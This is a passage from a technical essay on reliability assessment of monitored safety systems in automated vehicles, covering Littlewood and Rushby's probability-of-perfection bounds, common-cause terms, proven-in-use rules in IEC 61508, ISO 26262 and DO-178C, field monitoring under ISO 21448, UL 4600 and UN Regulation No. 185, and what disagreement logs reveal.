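1. The system can fail only in the bottom right cell, so P(system fails) = P(monitor misses, given that the primary fails and the monitor is imperfect) × P(primary fails and monitor is imperfect).
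2. Nobody knows the first factor, so Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1. They assume that an imperfect monitor misses every dangerous failure of the primary. This leaves P(system fails) ≤ P(primary fails and monitor is imperfect).
3. These two events are independent once pA and pB are known, so

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

The assumption in step 2 is very pessimistic, since a monitor with one obscure fault would still catch most failures. But without that assumption, the assessor would have to know how often a faulty monitor fails when the primary fails, which is the original problem of dependence.

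Step 3 works because imperfection is a property of the monitor's program, not of the demand. Fog, for example, does not make a perfect monitor imperfect. If the primary fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, but this gives no information about whether the monitor is perfect. Whether the monitor misses a particular failure, however, does depend on the demand. Hard demands can therefore link the monitor's misses to the primary's failures, so the equation must again include the covariance between the two components' difficulties.

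The independence is conditional on the values of pA and pB. An assessor who doesn't know these values may learn something about one from the other.

If pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. This is an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect and the system may fail on as many as one demand in a thousand. The chance of no failure over a million demands is therefore at least 99%. An assessor who treated 10⁻⁵ as a known failure rate would expect about ten failures and put the chance of avoiding them all at about 0.005%. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) warn against this mistake in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. The distinction matters for a fleet of cars with identical software, because if the monitor is imperfect in one car, it is imperfect in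 all of them.

The bound is useless for the lidar monitor in the earlier fog example. That monitor is known to miss some failures, so pB is 1 and the bound equals the controller's own pfd of 0.00199. The actual probability of joint failure was about 20 times lower, but the bound does not take into account how many failures an imperfect monitor catches.

### Common faults and the term C

In practice, the assessor has to estimate both pA and pB, and the two estimates may be linked. Suppose the primary fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement. If the monitor's developers relied on the same requirement, the assessor now has reason to think worse of the monitor too. When the assessor believes that high values of pA and pB tend to occur together, the expected value of their product is greater than the product of their expected values.

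Littlewood and Rushby argue that hard demands are no reason to link the estimates, because a primary's failures in fog say nothing about whether the monitor has a fault somewhere. In their view, the only sound reason is concern about common causes, such as a misread requirement or a shared mechanism. They put all such concerns into a single probability, C. If a common fault exists, they assume the worst, which is that both components are certain to fail. The bound becomes

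P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

Here PA and PB are the assessor's expected values of pA and pB, assuming there is no common fault. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They consider ordinary testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴, which covers the value for PA.

Half of the result comes from C, and C's share grows as the components improve. Ladkin's *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a PB of 10⁻³. This makes the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect, but the bound falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The bound would still be 10⁻⁵ if the monitor were certain to be perfect.

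### Claim limits

The value of C comes from regulatory custom. British assessors commonly impose a claim limit, a failure probability below which they will not accept a claim however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby put the usual limit at around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and cite a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults in British civil nuclear plants. That recommendation dates from the 2006 edition of the nuclear regulator's principles. A new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), has gone out for consultation.

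Claim limits reflect doubts that never disappear. Every safety argument rests on someone's understanding of what the plant or vehicle can encounter, and more testing of the same design does little to check that understanding. ONR also warns its inspectors that computer-based safety systems are "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment".

Littlewood and Rushby think that 10⁻⁷ could be a plausible probability for common faults alone, but they suggest 10⁻⁵ so that C also covers any other link between the assessor's estimates. This is prudent, but nobody measured the number, and the bound cannot be lower than C. If PA and PB were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, which approaches the range that trains and other mass transit systems need, but the bound would still be 10⁻⁵. They concede that C is very difficult to assess, and that their method may be inadequate for systems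 that need extremely low failure probabilities.

### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid C by requiring the assessor to state only a separate limit for each component and a level of confidence in it, without saying how the two are linked. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, the assessor is 95% confident that the primary's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that the monitor's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The assessor can then be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

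Multiplying the two claims gives a bound of 10⁻⁸. The product can exceed this bound only if at least one claim is wrong. The chance of that is at most the sum of the two doubts, 5% + 10% = 15%, whether or not the doubts have a common source.

The remaining 15% matters as much as the 10⁻⁸, because the rule does not limit how bad the system might be if a claim is wrong. Littlewood and Povyakalo show this with an assessor who is 95% confident in a limit of 10⁻⁵ for the primary and 95% confident in 10⁻² for the monitor. The assessor can be 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷, but the best guaranteed limit on its expected value is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. This is because the assessor has not ruled out a 5% chance that both claims are wrong and both components fail on every demand.

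An assessor who can exclude such extremes gets a much better bound. If the primary's pfd is certainly below 10⁻³ and the monitor's probability of imperfection is certainly below 10⁻¹, the expected pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. The argument then depends mostly on those two certainties, which need evidence of their own.

### Continuous operation and false alarms

For a monitored primary that operates continuously, as a car's controller does, Littlewood and Rushby replace the pfd with a failure rate. They also treat misses and false alarms separately, because a monitor might be perfect in one respect and not in the other:

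missed failures per hour ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁

false alarms per hour ≤ M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂

The following values are invented for a car:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| FA | Rate of dangerous failures of the primary | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| PB₁ | Probability that the monitor has a fault that can cause a miss | 10⁻³ |
| M₁ | Rate of missed failures due to shared parts, such as a common sensor | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
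| FB₂ | Rate of false alarms if the monitor has a fault that can cause them | 10⁻³ per hour |
| PB₂ | Probability that the monitor has such a fault | 10⁻³ |
| M₂ | Rate of false alarms due to shared parts | 10⁻⁸ per hour |

With these values, the limits are 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ missed failures per hour and about 10⁻⁶ false alarms per hour. The monitor reduces the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of about 900 but introduces a new hazard, false alarms, which may occur nine times as often as missed failures. To compare the two, Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by the severity of its worst consequence and add the results. If needless emergency braking were a tenth as severe as a missed failure, the two would contribute about equally to the risk.

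The monitor alone causes false alarms, and no second component can prevent them. If false alarms have serious consequences, PB₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing can relax this requirement by showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm, but only if the tests produce no false alarms, because a single one would prove that the monitor is imperfect.

The term C is missing from these formulas. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a simple check of a safety property differs so much from a complex primary that an assessor's estimates for the two can be independent, apart from the shared parts covered by M₁ and M₂. Their argument would be hard to accept for the braking monitor in the earlier dependent failure analysis, where an assessor should keep C because one team wrote the requirements for both components.

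### A faultless monitor of the wrong property

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran short of fuel in the tanks that fed its engines, although its other tanks held plenty. One engine shut down and another nearly did, according to *AD 2006-0287* (2006), a safety directive from EASA, the European aviation regulator. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely.

AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus A340-642, G-VATL, 9 February 2005* (2007) describes a failure in an aircraft's fuel control system. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. The one in charge could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could detect that it was low, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded this device because its logic determined that at least one fuel computer was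 still working.

Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data than the separate device. As a result, one mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer disabled both the fuel transfer and the warning. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. A wrong distribution would show up early in the flight, and a warning about it seems unlikely to be false.

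On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The reported rates were real, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor had worked exactly as its designers specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for this aircraft, and suggest alternatives such as adding checksums to the data.

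How well a property indicates danger varies from one demand to another, so Littlewood and Rushby say that it has a reliability and cannot be perfect or imperfect. An assessor who claims perfection only for the monitor's software therefore needs a second term:

P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB + P(primary fails and the monitored property does not reveal it).

Suppose the lidar monitor's software has a 99% chance of being perfect, and all the misses in the fog example occur because scattered laser light hides the obstacle. The first term is 0.00199 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The second is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, five times as large, and it is an ordinary joint failure probability with the usual problems of dependence. If the assessor instead counts the blindness in fog as an imperfection of the monitor, pB equals 1. Either way, the developer cannot claim 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the car.

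### Evidence for the probability of perfection

The most obvious objection to the argument is that nobody knows how to justify a value for pB. Littlewood and Rushby admit that people have no experience of assessing such probabilities, but they consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a very simple monitor with a formal specification and a computer-checked proof that the program satisfies it. Developers can also use software that generates a monitor directly from its specification.

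Even with a proof, the claim that a monitor has no faults can be wrong in several ways. Ladkin lists unsound verification tools and a specification that is contradictory, wrong or incomplete. (Misunderstood requirements belong in C.) An assessor can assign each of these a probability, and Ladkin thinks the total could come to about 10⁻³. But these probabilities are expert judgements about rare mistakes, and there is little data for checking whether such experts are right.

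Testing provides little support for the claim that a monitor has no faults. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run without failures may mean that the monitor is perfect, or only that its probability of failure on demand is very small. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's limited initial beliefs, confidence in perfection does not increase even after infinitely many successful tests.

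They therefore propose a weaker claim, which they call quasi-perfection. A monitor is quasi-perfect if its pfd is below some tiny value ε that makes no practical difference. A reactor protection channel might face two demands a year for 50 years, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance that it never fails in service. If pB is now the probability that the monitor is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

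P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Tests can support this claim, but only in very large numbers. In one illustration, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor is confident that at least 22% of programs from the same development process would be perfect. The upper limit on pB is 78% after one successful test, still 74% after 100,000, and 0.014% after ten million. If the assessor is instead confident that at least 90% of such programs are perfect, the limit falls from 10% to 2.5% after 100,000 tests. The limit therefore depends mainly on the initial belief in the development process until the tests number in the millions. A fleet of cars also needs a far smaller ε than a reactor. To have a 99% chance of no monitor failure in a billion demands, the fleet would need an ε of about 10⁻¹¹.

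### When failures occur

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens to the argument when an assessor updates it with failure records. Popov used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and kept the assumption that an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the primary.

Suppose the primary fails once and the monitor catches the failure. An imperfect monitor would, by assumption, certainly have missed it, so the probability that the monitor is perfect jumps to 100%, whatever it was before. In one of Popov's examples, that probability starts at 50%, and one caught failure of the primary in 5,000 demands is enough to "prove" that the whole system is perfect.

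This conclusion is unreasonable because an imperfect monitor that catches 95% of failures would probably have caught this one too. Once an assessor allows for that, the catch raises the probability of perfection only from 50% to about 51%. The assumption is pessimistic when it replaces an unknown miss rate but far too optimistic when an assessor uses it to interpret a catch. The bound remains valid for given values of pA and pB, but an assessor must not combine the assumption with a record of caught failures to argue that the monitor is perfect.

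Popov proved that updating even on a record without failures may introduce dependence between previously independent estimates for the primary and the monitor, in which case multiplying their expected values is no longer justified.

One confirmed miss by the monitor proves that it is imperfect, so pB, the probability of imperfection, becomes 1. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, the bound rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻³, and the monitor no longer contributes to the claim. By contrast, one failure in 5,000 demands changes an ordinary reliability estimate without making it worthless. Littlewood and Rushby say that if assurance testing or verification reveals a fault, the developer must replace the whole monitor. Correcting the fault and keeping the old value of pB would ignore the evidence that the development process can produce an imperfect monitor.

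Such evidence is easy to overlook because the system remains safe on a demand where the monitor would have missed a failure but the primary happened to work. Popov shows that an assessor who counts only system failures will record a success and become more confident, although the claim of perfection no longer holds. Developers may also blame every miss on the monitored property and insist that the software is perfect. If they are right, every such miss belongs in the second term of the bound for imperfect properties.

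### Learned monitors

This argument almost never works for a learned monitor. If a neural network detects 98% of the obstacles in lidar data during its acceptance test, the 2% it misses show that it has faults, so pB, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1. A better network might pass the test without an error, but it would still be too complex for a claim of perfection to be plausible, and there is no precise specification against which to prove it correct.

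Littlewood and Povyakalo state that none of their results apply if both components are too complex for anyone to claim that either might be free of faults, and they name some complex control and guidance systems as examples. A developer can still use the argument by confining learning to the primary and giving the monitor a simple rule, such as braking when enough laser reflections come from within the stopping distance. If this monitor misses too many obstacles or brakes too often, and only a learned monitor would perform well enough, the developer has to estimate how often the two components fail together.

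## What standards let operating records prove

Operating records can include real occasions on which the controller failed and the monitor either caught the failure or missed it, which a design analysis cannot supply. Standards and regulations give these records two uses. Before approval, a developer can offer a long record with few failures as a reason to accept a component without some of the usual development evidence. After release, the developer has to keep collecting data in case the product's behavior differs from the assumptions behind the approval.

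The rules for crediting operating records before approval mostly cover failures of a single item, while the reporting duties after release mostly cover the whole vehicle. Failure independence is a relationship between two components in the vehicle, so an assessor has to check which failures a record includes before using it to support a claim of independence.

### Proven in use in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, whose 2010 edition still applies, calls the first kind of credit "proven in use". If a pressure switch has worked in many chemical plants for years, its manufacturer can use this history as evidence that dangerous design faults are unlikely, instead of showing that its engineers followed every development step in the standard.

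The switch must have a clearly specified and limited function. The earlier conditions of use must match the new ones, or be close enough that the manufacturer can show the differences do no harm. These conditions include the environment, the configuration and the connections to other equipment, since a change in any of them might trigger a hidden design fault.

Part 7 of the standard contains guidance on the statistics. Past demands must resemble future ones, there must have been a mechanism that would have detected any failure, and there must have been no failures. If a component's probability of failure on demand is p, the chance that it survives n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so 3,000 demands without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻³. For equipment that operates continuously, the same calculation uses hours instead of demands.

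### Proven in use in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers the processes that support car development, including the "proven in use argument" (BSI, *Road vehicles. Functional safety. Supporting processes*). For this argument, the developer names a "candidate", which can be a single part or a whole system carried over from an earlier car. In a worked example in the accompanying guideline, ISO (2012), the developer defines the candidate, analyses what has changed since the earlier car and then compares the operating record with target values.

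The record counts observable incidents, which are failures reported to the manufacturer that the candidate caused and that could have violated a safety goal. If incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). ISO 26262 requires 70% confidence, so this chance must be no more than 30%, which means λt must be at least about 1.2. The target rate for ASIL D is 10⁻⁹ incidents per hour, so the record must cover about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A single incident raises the requirement to about 2.4 billion hours.

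| Standard and level | Limit on failures | Failure-free record required |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, acting on demand, levels 1 to 4 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30 to 30,000 demands |
| IEC 61508, continuous operation, levels 1 to 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300,000 to 300 million hours |
| ISO 26262, ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 12 million hours |
| ISO 26262, ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 120 million hours |
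| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1.2 billion hours |

The IEC figures are for 95% confidence. At that level, ASIL D would need 3 billion hours.

A large car maker can collect 1.2 billion hours on a brake controller in one year if three million cars each run for 400 hours. A robotaxi fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each on the road for 20 hours a day, would need about 55 years. Throughout that time, the candidate would have to stay unchanged, or the company would need evidence that no change affected its safety. The argument therefore suits mature parts that manufacturers carry over from one model to the next, while driving software that changes several times a year will hardly ever qualify.

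### Product service history in DO-178C

DO-178C, the 2011 aviation software standard, has a similar provision called product service history. It doesn't set a required number of hours. The applicant proposes an amount to the certification authority based on how critical the software is, how closely the earlier use resembles the new one, which of the standard's objectives the history is meant to satisfy, and what other evidence exists.

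The applicant has to know exactly which version of the software flew and what changed during the period. Problem reporting must have been good enough for any failure in service to reach the people who kept the records. A history from one type of aircraft may be of little use for another if the software receives different inputs or performs different functions there.

Flight hours can also be a poor measure of experience for software that rarely has to act, such as a safety monitor or an aircraft's stall protection. Stall-protection software might run for a million hours and intervene a dozen times. The million hours are good evidence about false alarms, but only the dozen interventions test whether the software acts when it should.

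Under DO-178C, credit for operating records counts towards the standard's objectives for developing and verifying software. The standard warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level, so earning this credit for both a controller and its monitor does not give an applicant two failure probabilities that could be multiplied to get the probability of both failing.

### Credit for one component and credit for two

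In the fog example, the controller and the monitor each failed on 1,990 of a million demands. If a developer compiled a separate record for each, the totals would be the same whether the components had failed together 4 times, as independence predicts, or 101 times, as they did. Separate credit for two components therefore provides no evidence that they fail independently.

A developer can avoid assuming that the primary component and its safety monitor fail independently by treating the pair as a single candidate, the item whose operating record is assessed. The record then measures joint failures directly. However, the pair must accumulate all the required hours together, and a significant change to either component puts the whole record in doubt.

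Another option is to count only the demands on which the controller fails, since the monitor's job is to act then. Over all demands, the monitor's pfd is 0.00199, which falls within level 2 of IEC 61508. On the 1,990 demands where the controller failed, the monitor failed 101 times, or 5.1%, which is only level 1. IEC 61508 requires past demands to resemble future ones, so 5.1% is the right figure. It is the complement of the monitor's coverage, so multiplying it by the controller's pfd gives the correct probability of joint failure, but only for this controller in this mix of weather.

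IEC 61508 gives operating experience some weight in judging common causes. The questionnaire for estimating β, the share of failures that redundant units have in common, includes questions about whether the same hardware has been used for more than five years in similar environments and whether the company analyses all field failures and uses the results to improve the design. Good answers lower β, which raises the claimed reliability of the redundant units. This is only weak support for a claim of independence, because a company can give good answers without ever having counted a joint failure, and the method covers only hardware.

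Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend using safety monitors to reduce the trust needed in a learned component. They advise against assuming that failures are independent, and recommend basing estimates of how correlated failures are on experimental data where possible. This is advice to developers and regulators, and approval does not require following it.

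### Field monitoring in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, was the first of the car standards discussed here to treat the time after release as a source of new hazards. The 2022 edition requires the developer to set up a field monitoring process before release. The developer uses it to find hazards that the analysis missed, conditions that expose unknown weaknesses, and changes in the world that make an old assumption false, such as a new kind of vehicle on the road. The developer then evaluates the risk of each finding and decides what to do, which may mean changing the software or restricting where the function can operate.

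For a monitored car, this process can test the list of shared conditions that experts drew up at design time. If the list includes fog and rain but not tunnels, and controller errors and late alarms are both common in tunnels, the developer has found a new common cause. But the data belong to the developer, and ISO 21448 is a technical standard, so an outside authority sees the results only if a regulation or contract gives it access.

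### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires safety performance indicators, each of which is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The indicator shows whether that claim still holds, whereas an ordinary performance figure, such as hard stops per thousand kilometres, describes how well the car drives. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to find the cause and correct the product or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

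A developer can attach such an indicator to a claim about joint failures. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the monitor misses at most 1% of the controller's dangerous failures in every kind of weather the car may drive in. In the earlier example, the true figure in fog is 10%. After 30,000 demands, the car has met fog about 300 times, the controller has failed about 30 of those times, and the monitor has missed about three of the failures. If the claim were true, the probability of three or more misses in 30 would be about 0.3%. The indicator can therefore expose the false claim quickly, provided that someone establishes which component was right each time.

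To confirm the same claim with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 controller failures in fog without a single miss, which would take some 300,000 demands. Much of the appeal of indicators is that they need less operating data than a proven-in-use argument does, because a few bad events are enough to cast doubt on a claim.

Companies and regulators also distinguish between lagging indicators, which record outcomes such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators, which record precursors such as near misses. The European Commission tested leading indicators on recordings from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks documents on vehicle rules, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored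 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

These results support using near misses as warnings, but they do not show that the same thresholds work for automated cars, which may crash for different reasons than human drivers do. A short distance to the car ahead also does not show whether the controller, the monitor or another driver caused it.

### Reporting duties in the UN regulation

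In June 2026, United Nations committees voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and established a Global Technical Regulation, both on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The UN Regulation is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

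Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the contracting parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the United States almost certainly will not do so.

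According to Sidley, the draft global text requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities, and use the lessons to refine their list of hazards. Each vehicle must also have a data storage system that records safety-related performance. The data must be retrievable through an electronic interface in standard formats, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret them.

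The reports cover "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The draft regulation sets no numerical performance limits and prescribes no particular technology. Manufacturers do not need a separate monitor if the safety case shows that the complete system is free from unreasonable risk. The reported occurrences are therefore mainly events in which the driving system as a whole performed badly. These include crashes that result from a joint failure, but the report need not show that two components failed at once.

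Without numerical limits, the manufacturer and the authority have to judge whether a trend is bad and what to do about it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to make this step more definite with measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, leading safety indicators, and explicit links from findings to corrective action and to a review of the approval. It also proposed emergency recovery plans for fleet-wide failures. These plans would matter if a common cause turned up in software that the whole fleet shares.

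Britain raised more basic problems in the same round of talks, including a definition of "critical occurrence" with inconsistent logic, reporting templates with missing rows, and quantities without units. Two manufacturers could therefore report the same event differently, and an authority comparing their records might mistake a difference in reporting for a difference in safety. In-service reporting is on the agenda for the working group's meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

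National rules differ in how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires the companies it names to report a crash if the automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused certain damage or injury. If the monitor catches a failure in time to prevent a crash, the order requires no report. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal for Britain, would base reporting on the safety case. A manufacturer would have to tell the regulator immediately about an event that invalidates the safety case, and would send other monitoring data periodically so that trends become visible and the regulator can investigate.

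Under the British proposal, a single joint failure would invalidate a safety case that claimed that kind of failure was impossible, even if nobody was injured. If the safety case claimed only that such failures were rare, the same event would just be included in a periodic report.

### One alarm under two regimes

Suppose a car with the lidar monitor is driving on a motorway at dusk. The monitor detects something in the lane and triggers emergency braking, but the controller has not reacted. The car stops and nobody is hurt. Whether the alarm was a success depends on what was in the lane.

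A car can save the evidence needed to check whether its primary components and monitors fail independently. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built a test vehicle in which several neural networks interpret the surroundings and one monitor compares their results. A second monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. When either monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle automatically records data. If the networks disagreed, the recording includes the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs. Aslam and colleagues intend these recordings for retraining the networks and extending the tests, but an assessor could use them too.

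Engineers examine the saved data and decide whether the object was a ladder or only spray from a lorry. Under the proven in use rules of ISO 26262, the entry then counts as follows:

| Candidate | Object was a ladder | Object was only spray |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Incident: it failed to brake | No incident |
| Monitor | No incident | Incident: needless braking could cause a crash |
| Controller and monitor together | No incident | Incident: needless braking could cause a crash |

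If it was a ladder, a developer who wants ASIL D credit for the controller now needs about 2.4 billion hours instead of 1.2 billion, while a developer who wants credit for the monitor can keep counting. Neither developer adds the alarm to a count of joint failures. It would be valuable there because it records one of the rare occasions when the controller failed and the monitor had the chance to miss the failure.

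Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer would first ask whether the event is reportable. There was no collision, so the most likely category is a performance issue that poses an unreasonable risk. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a deviation, degradation or limitation affecting the system's ability to drive within its declared conditions. A manufacturer might argue that the system as a whole had no such limitation because it stopped for the ladder. An authority might answer that if the controller overlooks ladders, the car depends on the monitor alone to stop for them.

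If the manufacturer decides that the event is not reportable, the entry stays in its own monitoring system, but it should still lead the manufacturer to update the hazard list. Ten ladder events in a month would be harder to dismiss. The natural response is to retrain the controller, but the proven in use argument depends on an unchanged candidate. A developer who acts promptly on field data will therefore keep losing the operating record that earns credit before approval.

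### Arguments over wider credit

Supporters of a larger role for operating records point out that no test programme can reproduce real traffic. In a conference abstract published by AutoSens, a speaker from the European Commission argued that safety assessment of complex automated vehicles must continue throughout their lifetime and that feedback from operation is essential for preventing accidents. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating automated motorway driving may take 6.62 billion kilometres. A million cars that each drive 10,000 kilometres a year on motorways would cover this distance in about eight months.

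Large fleets also encounter combinations of conditions that nobody would think to stage in a test. This is the best argument for giving operating records more credit as evidence of failure independence. A fleet that meets fog, low sun and spray in their natural proportions also provides the right mix of easy and hard demands for estimating how often the primary component and its monitor fail together.

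The main objection to relying on operating records is that software changes. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 article by Connected Automated Driving, lists wear, over-the-air updates, new regulations and shifting patterns of use among the changes that affect a vehicle after its sale. It concludes that authorities need continuous monitoring, but describes in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational". These changes are also a reason to be careful about giving credit for past operation, since eight months of motorway driving may include several versions of the controller. How much of the old record still counts after an update depends on what changed, which is a question for the rules on approving updates.

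The second objection is that the most serious events are rare. Littlewood and colleagues have long made this point about testing, and it applies equally to operation. Before the failure in Taipei, the A330 had completed 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar event. From that record, an assessor could have claimed with 95% confidence that the probability of such an event was below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight cycle. The claim was reasonable and may well have been true, but that limit is far less strict than the one in a billion per flight hour that aviation authorities expect for catastrophic failures.

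Reporting also creates bad incentives. The manufacturer usually classifies the entries, and if credit depends on the result, it benefits from classifying a doubtful controller failure as a false alarm by the monitor. A high reporting threshold has a similar effect, because failures the monitor catches are never reported to the authority. The Commission's proposed measurable criteria would limit the manufacturer's discretion, and its proposed confidentiality rules might make companies more willing to share data. Somebody independent would still need to check a sample of the entries.

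End-to-end systems, in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task, make such checks harder. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that the opacity of these systems raises concerns about reproducing events and finding root causes after accidents. Proven in use credit requires the developer to attribute each failure to a particular candidate, and field monitoring requires an explanation good enough to correct the hazard list. Engineers can still count a failure if they know that the controller missed a ladder but not why, though they will find it much harder to judge whether the next version or the monitor has the same weakness.

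These objections are stronger against granting credit before approval than against monitoring afterwards. A regulator who grants credit for a flawed record may approve an unsafe car, but the same record is still useful for monitoring if it reveals a few joint failures. The European Commission's proposed leading indicators would be a practical starting point. A manufacturer could report how often the monitor intervened, how many interventions were justified and how many came too late, broken down by weather and software version. Authorities would then see controller failures that they currently miss because the monitor caught them.

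## What a disagreement log shows and what it hides

A disagreement log records each time the monitor contradicted the primary, in testing or in operation. It is easy to collect because the vehicle can detect disagreements without a human reviewer. However, when the primary fails and the monitor misses the failure, there is no disagreement to record. The log therefore leaves out joint failures, the events that matter most to a claim of failure independence.

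### Live intervention, silent running and replay

With live intervention, the monitor controls the brakes, and the log contains every alarm and what happened next. The data come from real operation, but each alarm changes the course of events. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if the car brakes and nobody is hurt, this does not show that braking was necessary.

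In silent running, often called shadow mode, the monitor runs beside the primary but cannot act on its alarms, so events unfold as they would without it and false alarms do no harm. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial for a monitor that checks an AI agent's output. On the first run, a rule that treats repeated boilerplate as a sign of fabricated content flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated for good reason. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no alarms in the following 26 days. The trial revealed a false alarm that would have recurred daily, but the later lack of alarms could mean either that the agent made no errors or that the monitor missed them.

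Silent running is harder with a car because a trained driver has to be ready to take over, and each takeover is also an intervention.

Replay means running the components again on recorded data. Engineers can repeat the same drive with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did in simulation. But recorded traffic doesn't react, so if the replayed car brakes where the real one did not, the recorded car behind may drive straight through it.

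*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators near Phoenix, Arizona. Whenever an operator switched off automated driving, engineers at Waymo, a robotaxi company, simulated what the same software version would have done next. If the simulated car overlapped the recorded position of another road user, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of human reactions.

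In more than 99.9% of these cases, the simulation produced no contact. Only a tiny fraction of the takeovers involved safety, so counting each one as a caught failure would have greatly overstated the number of failures caught. Counting only real contacts would have left out 29 of the 47 contacts in the published data, which occurred only in simulation. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their models gave one fixed response to each situation, although real drivers vary.

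*VP-AutoTest* (2025) applies the same idea during test drives. After a takeover, the test platform keeps the driving system running in parallel to identify unnecessary takeovers, where the system could have handled the situation itself.

### What each entry needs

An entry that contains only the time of an alarm is almost useless. Salako and Muhammad describe a log of every decision the monitor makes, with the software version, synchronised inputs and tags for the operating conditions. To support a claim about joint failures, a log needs the following:

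| Information | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs to both components, before and after the decision | Reviewers can work out what was really there, and engineers can replay the event |
| Both outputs | An alarm alone does not show what the primary was about to do |
| Versions of the software, map and settings | An update can change how often either component fails |
| Timing on a common clock | A correct alarm may have come too late |
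| Weather, light, road type and speed | Failure rates can differ greatly between conditions |
| Exposure, meaning the number of demands in each condition | Without the uneventful demands, nobody can calculate a rate |
| Outcome, such as a collision or near miss | It provides evidence that does not come from either component |

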